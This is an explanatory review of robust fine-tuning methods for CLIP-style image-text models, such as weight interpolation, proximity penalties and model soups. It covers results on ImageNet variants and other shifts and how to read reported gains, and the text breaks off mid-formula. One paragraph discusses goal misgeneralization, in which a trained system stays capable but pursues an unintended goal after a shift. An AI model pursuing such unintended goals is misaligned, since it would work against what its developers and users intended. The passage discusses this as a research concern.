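# How far robust fine-tuning results extend beyond image-text models and natural-image shifts

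## What robust fine-tuning showed on image-text models

Robust fine-tuning methods aim to adapt a machine-learning model to a task without losing its accuracy on data unlike the data used to adapt it. They start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on broad data, such as images and text from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on data for one task, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them. This usually raises accuracy on in-distribution data, meaning test data drawn in the same way as the fine-tuning data. Under a distribution shift, the test data differs from the fine-tuning data. On such out-of-distribution data, a model can be less accurate than it was before fine-tuning.

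That comparison only makes sense if the pretrained model can do the task at all without fine-tuning. A model used this way is called a zero-shot model, and most of the evidence on robust fine-tuning comes from one family of them, CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images and their accompanying texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors (embeddings) of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs. The training method, called contrastive training, raises the similarity between the image and text embeddings in the N true pairs and lowers it in the other N² − N possible pairings.

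To classify an image, the user writes a caption for every class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a lemon") and runs the captions through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose caption embedding lies closest to the image embedding:

predicted class = argmax over c of f(x) · g(t_c)

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(t_c) is the embedding of the caption for class c. The caption embeddings do not depend on the image, so the user can compute them once and stack them into a matrix. This matrix works exactly like the final layer of an ordinary classifier, so it is a sensible starting point for that layer in fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network, without using any of the 1.28 million images used to train ResNet-50. CLIP was also much more robust than ImageNet-trained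 models of equal accuracy.

### The five ImageNet variants

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. According to *TRACER* (2026), which presents a newer fine-tuning method, it has become standard practice to fine-tune CLIP on the training images, then measure accuracy on the validation images and on five other test sets that share ImageNet's categories. The descriptions and sizes below draw on *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and on *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a paper on adversarial robustness.

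- **ImageNet-V2** repeats the collection of the ImageNet test set with new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, 10,000 images in each version. Of the five it stays closest to ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-R** changes the medium. Its 30,000 images show 200 of the classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures, embroidery, origami and toys.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** replaces photographs with black-and-white sketches, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
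- **ObjectNet** keeps to photographs but varies the camera angle, the pose of the object and the background. It has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A** holds 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

All five test sets are natural shifts, meaning none was made by altering ImageNet pictures, for example by adding noise or changing the contrast. But they differ in how they were built and how many classes they cover. ImageNet-A consists of images that one older network misclassified, so it is hard for similar models but may not be hard for CLIP. Accuracy on a 200-class set is also not directly comparable to accuracy on 1,000 classes. Most papers report the plain average of the five.

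### The methods

θ₀ denotes the weights of the zero-shot model, including the final layer built from captions, and θ₁ denotes the weights after fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning starts at θ₀ and minimises the cross-entropy loss on the labelled training images, Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ). This loss has no term for preserving abilities that the training images do not require.

**Weight interpolation (WiSE-FT)** leaves the fine-tuning alone and changes what happens afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take the weighted average of the two sets of weights, number by number:

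θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned weights, with α = 0 giving the zero-shot model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute, and trying another α needs no new training.

It is not obvious that this should work. If fine-tuning touches only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs of the two models, which is an old and well-understood trick. But a whole network is not linear in its weights, and averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points gives a network no better than a random classifier. Interpolation needs a *low-loss linear path* between θ₀ and θ₁. That is a straight line in the space of weights along which the loss stays at or below the corresponding mix of the losses at the two ends:

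L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≤ (1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁), for every α between 0 and 1

The right-hand side is the result of sending each image to the fine-tuned model with probability α and to the zero-shot model otherwise, without any averaging. Wortsman and colleagues checked the equivalent condition for accuracy on ImageNet and all five variants, and it held for every α. On each test set, the interpolated model also beat both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models at some α. They left open why the line has this shape and how error on ImageNet relates to error on shifted data along it.

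**LP-FT** (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains only a new final layer, with the rest of the network frozen, and then trains the whole network. Full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, and starting with a final layer that already fits the task is meant to limit this. CLIP's final layer, built from captions, provides part of that benefit before fine-tuning begins.

**Proximity penalties** add a cost for moving away from the pretrained model while fine-tuning is still going on. They differ in where they measure the distance:

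- L2-SP measures it in the weights and adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- A KL penalty measures it in the outputs. If p₀ is the pretrained model's probability distribution over classes for an image and p_θ the current model's, one common form adds λ Σ_c p₀(c) log(p₀(c)/p_θ(c)), which is zero when the two agree. Distillation towards the zero-shot model, where the model being fine-tuned learns to match the zero-shot model's predictions, follows the same idea.
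- A penalty on hidden states adds λ‖r − r₀‖², where r and r₀ are the internal representations that the two models give to the same image.

**FLYP** ("finetune like you pretrain") is a 2023 method whose name the 2026 paper on adversarial robustness borrows. It drops the cross-entropy loss and fine-tunes with CLIP's own pretraining loss. Each label becomes a caption, and both encoders keep learning. With sᵢₖ for the similarity between image i and caption k in a batch of B pairs, and τ for a temperature that scales the similarities, the loss is

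L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖᵢ/τ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm asks for the right caption given the image, the other for the right image given the caption.

**Model soups** average the weights of several fine-tuned models, rather than those of one fine-tuned model and its pretrained parent. The developer fine-tunes M copies of the same pretrained model with different settings, such as learning rates, which requires M rounds of fine-tuning. The uniform soup is θ = (1/M) Σₘ θₘ, where θₘ denotes the weights of the m-th fine-tuned copy.

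### The 2021 result

Wortsman and colleagues ran their main experiment on CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, a large CLIP model that takes images 336 pixels wide. They fine-tuned all its layers on ImageNet and set α to 0.5. Accuracies are in per cent.

| | ImageNet | Average of the five | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
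| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Interpolated | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered average accuracy across the five variants by 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, but fell on the other four, by 3 points on sketches and by more than 12 on ImageNet-A.

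Interpolation kept all of the ImageNet gain from fine-tuning and beat the zero-shot model on every variant. Across the variants, the interpolated model scored on average 8.3 points above the fine-tuned model and 3.5 above the zero-shot model. More than half of the gain over the zero-shot model came from ImageNet-V2 (9 points), where fine-tuning on ImageNet could help most; on ImageNet-R the gain was only 0.4 points. On the harder shifts, then, the method mostly reversed losses caused by fine-tuning, which is useful but more modest than making a model better at images unlike any in its fine-tuning data.

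In the same experiments, the even split performed nearly as well as choosing the best α separately for each column, which raised ImageNet accuracy only to 87.1 and the average of the variants to 77.4. Interpolation also made the results less dependent on the learning rate. On a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, two ten-epoch fine-tuning runs at different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so their ImageNet scores gave little indication of the difference in robustness. After interpolation, even the aggressive learning rate no longer forced a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift.

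When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer, however, interpolating at 0.5 raised average accuracy on the variants from 72.6 to 75.9 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2 to 83.7. They also tried penalising distance from the zero-shot weights, as in L2-SP, and using other learning rates and training lengths, but none of these matched the best combinations of ImageNet and shifted accuracy that interpolation reached. The only alternative that did was a running average of the weights over the course of training.

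### Later results on the same tests

Many methods have followed, and their papers usually report results for ViT-B/16. The table compares the older methods with two newer ones. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced R-Adapter, which trains small added modules and leaves the original weights frozen. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiVE, which adds a penalty to FLYP that pushes all embeddings to move by the same vector during fine-tuning, to preserve their relative positions.

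| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of the five | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| Standard fine-tuning | 80.7 | 52.8 | Kim and colleagues |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.3 | Kim and colleagues |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | Kim and colleagues |
| FLYP with interpolation | 82.9 | 63.1 | Kim and colleagues |
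| R-Adapter | 82.0 | 64.8 | Kim and colleagues |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | Suzuki and colleagues |
| DiVE with interpolation | 82.6 | 63.5 | Suzuki and colleagues |

The 2021 method has held up well. Four years later, DiVE with interpolation beat it by 0.9 points on ImageNet and 0.5 under shift, and the scores being compared come from two different papers. Standard fine-tuning, nominally the same baseline, scored 52.8 under shift for Kim and colleagues and 54.9 for Suzuki and colleagues. That 2.1-point difference is larger than any gap between the interpolated models and DiVE, so their ranking near the top means little.

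R-Adapter has the clearest lead, and it also leads on the large model from the 2021 experiment, with 86.8 on ImageNet and 78.9 on the variants, against 86.8 and 76.9 for WiSE-FT. But R-Adapter also interpolates. Before use, it scales its added modules by α, which amounts to mixing the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. On the smaller ViT-B/32, this step alone raised accuracy under shift by 5.8 points, out of 6.6 for the full method. On that same model, a uniform soup had the highest ImageNet accuracy (80.0, against 76.6 for WiSE-FT) but was slightly less accurate than WiSE-FT under shift (51.6 against 52.4), after training 72 times as many parameters.

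Results from 2026 are consistent with this. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that penalises changes to the image representation, using a dictionary of features learned from the pretrained model. It scored 82.9 on ImageNet and 64.6 on four of the five variants (all but ObjectNet). The 2021 figures for WiSE-FT on the same tests are 81.7 and 64.4. A squared penalty on the representation, with no dictionary, scored 82.8 and 64.5. Penalties applied during training can therefore do as well as interpolation afterwards, at least when they act on representations. A penalty that makes no reference to the pretrained model helps much less. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes one that favours simpler functions. It raised fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from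 53.7 to 55.3 on the five variants, still below the zero-shot model in the table.

Methods that perform similarly on the five ImageNet variants can differ considerably on other datasets. Suzuki and colleagues tested their ImageNet-tuned models, through captions, on ten other classification datasets, with subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images. The zero-shot model averaged 66.0. Standard fine-tuning reduced this to 35.7, while FLYP with interpolation kept 57.3 and DiVE 63.7. FLYP with interpolation and DiVE were 6.4 points apart on these datasets, compared with 0.9 on the ImageNet variants. A good average on the variants is therefore weak evidence that a method has preserved the pretrained model's abilities in general.

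These results appeal to people who worry about goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Fine-tuning data rarely fits only one goal, so a system may learn a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it once the situation changes. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones takes little compute, and if it preserves how a model behaves away from the fine-tuning data, it might also keep out some of these unintended goals. The ImageNet tests cannot show that it does, because they only count correct labels, and labeling a sketched lemon a tennis ball is an error that does not reveal a different goal. Detecting a wrong goal requires a situation in which the intended goal and the learned one call for different actions and the system can carry out either. Staying close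 to the pretrained model also would not help if that model never had the intended goal.

The main experiment behind the 2021 result also kept four conditions fixed. The shift changed how objects looked but not what the labels meant. The pretrained model was CLIP, which was trained contrastively on image-text pairs and classified 76.6 per cent of ImageNet correctly before fine-tuning. The output was one choice from a fixed list of classes, and the training signal was a correct label for every image. Wortsman and colleagues also reported gains on six further shifts and on three other pretrained models, but only for image classification, a limit they acknowledge.

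## How to read a reported gain

In the 2021 CLIP experiment, interpolation gained 8.3 points under shift over the fine-tuned model but only 3.5 over the zero-shot model. The 8.3-point gain matters to a developer who will fine-tune anyway and wants to know what averaging the weights adds. Someone who is deciding whether to fine-tune at all, and cares mainly about unfamiliar data, has more use for the 3.5-point gain.

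The two figures differ by the 4.8 points lost in fine-tuning. Setting α to 0, which undoes the fine-tuning, would therefore count as a 4.8-point gain over the fine-tuned model. Large improvements are easier to report when fine-tuning does more damage.

Neither figure adjusts for accuracy on ImageNet itself. The interpolated model was 10.2 points more accurate on ImageNet than the zero-shot model, and models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on its variants too. Some of the 3.5 points might therefore reflect only the higher ImageNet accuracy.

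### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a score that takes this into account. They give the example of one model that scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 under shift, and another that scores 90 and 76. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses 5. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its standard accuracy would predict:

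ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference test set, here ImageNet, and β(x) is the expected accuracy under shift of an ordinary model with reference accuracy x.

To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks trained on ImageNet with no special effort at robustness and measured each one on both test sets. They converted the accuracies with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, and fitted a straight line. Converted back to accuracies, the line is

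β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and w and b are its slope and intercept. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (0.95). It failed for ImageNet-A, the test set built from a ResNet-50's mistakes. Weaker networks score near chance there and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments instead.

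Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted the same kind of line to the average of all five variants and obtained w = 0.76 and b = −1.49. Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.6 per cent on ImageNet in the 2021 experiment, so the calculation runs:

- logit(0.766) = 1.186
- 0.76 × 1.186 − 1.49 = −0.589
- expit(−0.589) = 0.357

An ordinary ImageNet network with that accuracy should score about 35.7 per cent on the variants. CLIP scored 73.4, which gives it an effective robustness of 37.7 points. The same steps for the other two models give:

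| | ImageNet | Expected under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 35.7 | 73.4 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 21.0 |
| Interpolated | 86.8 | 48.5 | 76.9 | 28.4 |

By this measure, interpolation recovered less than half of what fine-tuning had lost, even though the interpolated model had the highest accuracy under shift. Its ImageNet accuracy raised its expected accuracy under shift by almost 13 points, but its actual accuracy rose by only 3.5. The interpolated model is still the better choice for someone who needs correct labels for sketches.

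A model can have a high effective robustness (ρ) and still perform poorly, so Taori and colleagues also measured *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy under shift when a method is applied to a model. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an unmodified ResNet-50. A useful method should improve both scores. The 8.3-point gain from interpolation is relative robustness, measured against standard fine-tuning.

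### When the baseline models are not comparable

The line above treats ImageNet as the reference for every model, but CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of reference can change which models look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million image-text pairs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a reference unlike its own training data, which lowers the accuracy expected of it under shift and makes its actual accuracy look better by comparison.

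Their remedy was to predict accuracy under shift from both references at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

For CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, another web collection, average effective robustness on four of the variants (all but ImageNet-A) fell from 5.96 points to zero with the new baseline. The new baseline was also a much better predictor, explaining 98 per cent of the variation between models on ImageNet-R, compared with 22 per cent for ImageNet alone.

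Shi and colleagues applied both versions to WiSE-FT. For models pretrained on LAION, WiSE-FT's effective robustness fell from 8.29 to 4.68 points, while that of ordinary fine-tuning rose from −1.29 to 2.01. WiSE-FT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 9.6 points to 2.7. For models pretrained on YFCC, it shrank from 4.3 to 1.9. A plausible reason is that interpolation restores accuracy on images like the pretraining data, so the matching accuracy under shift is expected once the second reference is included. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because it is unclear what an averaged model's training distribution is.

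Crabbé and colleagues knew of this objection but kept ImageNet as their only reference because they wanted to explain robustness to shifts away from ImageNet, which is also the practical concern for a developer who fine-tunes on ImageNet. The two-reference score is better for testing whether CLIP's pretraining produced general robustness, but it requires known training data and many models. Shi and colleagues used more than 100 models for each comparison, and OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training data.

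Even the simple version is hard to use outside image classification. A reward model learns to score responses from preferences between pairs of them. It normally starts from a pretrained language model, so there is no large family of ordinary models trained on preference data alone from which to fit β. Random guessing also gets half of the pairs right, so the logit line would need adjusting. A policy is a model that chooses actions, such as a robot's movements or a language model's next token. Its score may be a total reward with no fixed maximum, in which case the logit does not apply. A new environment can also change the best possible score.

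Even with enough models, accuracy in and out of distribution may not follow a usable trend. Shi and colleagues point to shifts on which the two move in opposite directions. Without a usable trend, the best option is to report both scores for the pretrained, fine-tuned and robustly fine-tuned models, and to compare methods at similar in-distribution scores.

### Sketches in the pretraining data

A test set can be out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data and still resemble the pretraining data. If CLIP learned to recognise sketches from web images during pretraining, a fine-tuning method that does well on ImageNet-Sketch is preserving that ability, and the result gives little reason to expect success on kinds of images absent from the pretraining data.

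Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such overlap in LAION-400M, a public collection that others have used to reproduce CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04 per cent. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35 per cent of the sketches with no close match in the data and up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate.

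To measure how much the similar images mattered, they retrained CLIP without them. They reduced LAION to about 200 million pairs and added the ImageNet training images. Then, for each test sketch, they removed every image that was closer to it than the most similar ImageNet training image. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4 per cent of the total, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. The ImageNet trend line predicts about 14 per cent for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

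But removing close matches to the test sketches leaves all the other sketches in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They applied it to the version of LAION from which the earlier study had removed close matches to all the ImageNet test sets. At least 6.4 per cent of the remaining images, some 12 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 per cent of the ImageNet training set. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images, all natural, and it did markedly worse on renditions. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well CLIP generalizes to kinds of images missing from its training data.

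The problem of close matches mainly affects how to read results on two of the five variants, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It affects the other three less because LAION was not noticeably more similar to them than ImageNet was. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, interpolation beat the zero-shot model by 2.0 and 2.2 points in the 2021 experiment. Those gains are better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar images than the scores on renditions, but they are small.

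### A badly tuned baseline

The gain over a fine-tuned model also depends on how that model was tuned. Two of Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP ViT-B/16 runs differed only by a factor of ten in learning rate. Their results were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under shift, which is about as large as the gain from interpolation over fine-tuning in the main experiment.

Tuning the baseline more carefully on ImageNet does not solve this and can make it worse. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points and accuracy under shift fell by 8. A developer who follows the usual procedure of keeping the rate with the best ImageNet score may therefore end up with a fragile baseline. Any method that changes the weights less will then look robust by comparison, even if simply lowering the learning rate would have worked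 as well.

A fair test compares the new method with a range of baseline settings, as Wortsman and colleagues did for WiSE-FT. Most papers give only one row of results for standard fine-tuning.

The zero-shot model's accuracy depends on the wording of the captions. Zero-shot CLIP gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet when the captions used ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's, slightly more than it had gained there from interpolation. Better names might also help the interpolated model.

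### Choosing alpha on the test data

Trying another α takes almost no extra work, so researchers can easily try many values and report the best. If they use the same test data to choose α and to report the final score, that score will tend to be too high, because the chosen value did best partly by chance on those examples. A developer who doesn't yet know what the shift will be also can't choose α this way.

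In *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, Xue and Xu (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to find clothing from written queries, and then interpolated the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. They tried ten values of the interpolation coefficient α and kept the one whose smallest margin over their two baselines, across all the evaluation benchmarks, was largest. That value was 0.4, and they report that the resulting model led on every metric of every benchmark. Their rule for choosing α came close to optimising for that result directly.

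Xue and Xu acknowledge that they chose α on the evaluation benchmarks, and they defend the choice on three grounds. They consider the risk of overfitting minimal because both ends of the interpolation are fixed and α is a single number. This is reasonable, since picking the best of ten neighbouring models is unlikely to raise the score much by chance. They add that any α from 0.3 to 0.6 would have beaten every baseline, but this is weaker support than it looks because they measured the range on the same benchmarks. Finally, they say that choosing α this way is standard practice for WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues did report scores for the best α on each test set, but they also reported results for a fixed α of 0.5, which did nearly as well and which they recommend when nothing is known about the target.

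The choice of α matters more when the margin is small. On Fashion200k, the main out-of-distribution benchmark, Xue and Xu measured the share of relevant images that appeared in the top ten results. The interpolated model scored 28.6%, the original 26.1% and the fine-tuned one 24.8%. Choosing among ten values of α is unlikely to explain gaps of that size, so the finding that the interpolated model beat the other two looks sound. Its lead over the strongest rival, a fashion model from the company Marqo, was only 0.3 points. That lead also depends on relevance judgments that Xue and Xu collected from a language model after finding that the benchmark's own answers favoured certain models. Under the original answers, the Marqo model was 2.7 points ahead.

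It is cleaner to fix α in advance or choose it on a shift that isn't used in the final score. The shift used to choose α should not closely resemble the one used for the score. When Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed pretraining images similar to ImageNet-R, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch also fell, from 50.2% to 46.9%, so choosing α on one and reporting accuracy on the other would still give an advantage.

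### Questions to put to a paper

- Is the gain over the fine-tuned model, the pretrained model or both, and what did each score before the method was applied?
- What happened to in-distribution accuracy?
- If the paper reports effective robustness, how many models set the trend, and what data did they train on?
- How many settings did the developers try for the baseline and for the new method, and on what data did they choose between them?
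- Who chose α, or the strength of a penalty, on which data, and does the result hold at a value fixed beforehand?
- Could the pretraining data contain examples of the shifted domain, and can anyone outside the developer check?
- Is the gain larger than the difference between two reasonable runs of the same baseline?

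## Image shifts other than the ImageNet variants

The five ImageNet variants mostly test whether a model still recognises an everyday object when its appearance changes. Many developers face other shifts, such as a camera in a new place, tissue images from another hospital, a class missing from the fine-tuning data, or a cue that predicted the label in training but no longer does.

Weight interpolation beat standard fine-tuning of CLIP-like classifiers on images from new places, new samples of familiar classes, and unseen bird classes. But it did no better than the zero-shot model on video frames or the unseen birds. The reported success on images from new hospitals came from ordinary fine-tuning. Interpolation lowered accuracy on all nine shifted datasets in a 2025 visual question answering benchmark, including one built to break misleading correlations.

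### New places, new samples and video frames

In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues tested WiSE-FT on six datasets beyond the ImageNet variants. FMoW consists of satellite images, with test images from different regions and times than the training images. iWildCam consists of camera-trap photographs of wild animals, with test images from different locations than the training images. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 repeat the collection of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames.

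The table gives scores under shift, with α at 0.5. The FMoW score is accuracy in the worst-performing region. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false alarms, then averages the scores so that rare species count as much as common ones. The other scores are plain accuracies.

| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated | Gain over fine-tuned | Gain over zero-shot |
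|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 | 25.7 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 | −0.4 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 | −6.1 |

The interpolated model's two largest gains over the fine-tuned model were on the video tests, where fine-tuning had reduced accuracy the most. It was less accurate there than the zero-shot model, so a developer who cared only about those videos would have done better to skip fine-tuning. Even with the best α for YTBB-Robust, chosen on the test itself, the interpolated model beat the zero-shot model by only 0.2 points. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer in the video tests, so these results don't show how well averaging whole networks would work.

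The results on new places are more impressive because CLIP could barely do either task without fine-tuning, scoring 28.0 on FMoW and 15.1 on iWildCam even on in-distribution images. Under shift, choosing at random between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models would give about 35 on FMoW and 28 on iWildCam, roughly the midpoint of their scores. Averaging their weights gave 49.5 and 46.1, better than either model alone, so low zero-shot accuracy is not enough reason to rule the method out.

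The gains were still modest compared with the losses from the shift. On FMoW, the fine-tuned model scored 73.3 in-distribution and 46.0 in the worst region under shift. Interpolation changed these scores to 73.0 and 49.5, so most of the gap remained. On iWildCam, interpolation also raised the in-distribution score, from 52.1 to 55.8, so part of the 6.2-point gain under shift may reflect a better classifier overall. The same may be true of CIFAR-10.1, where interpolation cut errors by about 40 per cent, because it also halved errors on CIFAR-10 itself, raising accuracy from 98.6 to 99.3.

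### New hospitals

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon. In Camelyon, the model must classify small tissue images by whether they contain tumour tissue. The out-of-distribution images come from hospitals that are not in the training set and may prepare and scan tissue differently.

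They reported both effective robustness (accuracy beyond the trend) and relative robustness (the change in accuracy under shift). They measured relative robustness against MSN ViT-B/16, an image model pretrained without text. Their scores for CLIP therefore mix the effect of the fine-tuning method with the effect of changing the pretrained model, and the differences between CLIP rows are more informative than the scores themselves. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the full training sets, in points:

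| | iWildCam, effective | iWildCam, relative | Camelyon, effective | Camelyon, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.5 | −23.2 | −14.6 | −28.5 |
| LP-FT | −3.6 | −6.1 | 0.4 | 11.3 |
| Model soup | 3.2 | −4.8 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

On iWildCam, only WiSE-FT had positive scores on both measures. This remained true when Singh and colleagues cut the training set from 129,809 images to 25,931, 12,973 and 1,370. The trend line fits iWildCam well (R² = 0.96), so WiSE-FT's 7.6-point lead over LP-FT in effective robustness suggests that interpolation did more than raise general accuracy. This supports the 2021 result on the same dataset, with a different measure and a smaller CLIP model.

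WiSE-FT also scores best on relative robustness on Camelyon, but Singh and colleagues set α to 1 there, which gives the fine-tuned model with no averaging. The result therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning, starting from a final layer built from captions. Averaging could add little because zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6 per cent on this two-class task, close to guessing.

The other methods were less reliable on Camelyon when training data was limited. With 15,000 training images, LP-FT with CLIP did no better under shift than the MSN reference. Model soups did no better than the reference with either 3,000 or 15,000 images, although both methods beat it with the full set of 302,436. Effective robustness is not very informative on Camelyon, because the trend line explains only half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50).

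Camelyon is also a narrow test of medical imaging. A model that classifies tissue patches correctly may still outline a tumour badly, and neither Singh and colleagues nor Wortsman and colleagues tested segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel.

### Small fine-tuning sets

Training a classifier on a few labelled images can give lower accuracy than using no labels. Singh and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a new final layer on one, five or about 13 ImageNet images per class. Averaged over the three set sizes, accuracy was 50.8 per cent on ImageNet and 27.5 per cent on the variants. CLIP's caption-based classifier, which used no labelled images, scored 67.9 and 57.4 per cent.

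The same procedure helped on the datasets where captions had failed. Averaged over the small training sets, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 16.8 to 19.1 per cent on iWildCam and from 51.6 to 77.3 per cent on Camelyon.

Interpolation limits the damage from small training sets, but the best α depends on how much data there is. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the final layer on 1 to 50 examples per class from seven datasets. With one example per class, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one, and values of α near 0 worked best. Larger values worked better with larger training sets. They measured only in-distribution accuracy here, so the results do not show which α is best under shift.

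They also fine-tuned the whole of CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 images per ImageNet class and interpolated at 0.5. Accuracies are in per cent.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 77.6 | 48.2 |
| Interpolated, 16 images per class | 72.4 | 78.5 | 49.7 |
| Interpolated, full training set | 81.7 | 78.7 | 53.9 |

Training on sixteen images per class gave almost the same result on ImageNet-R as training on the full set. This fits the idea that the method mostly preserves CLIP's existing ability to recognize paintings and cartoons, which more photographs would not improve. On ImageNet itself, using the full set added 9 points.

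A newer approach avoids changing the pretrained weights. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, builds on CLIP-Adapter, which adds a small trained network after the frozen image encoder. If x is the image embedding, the adapter computes A(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the trained weights. The new embedding is

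f(x) = (x + r·A(x)) / |x + r·A(x)|

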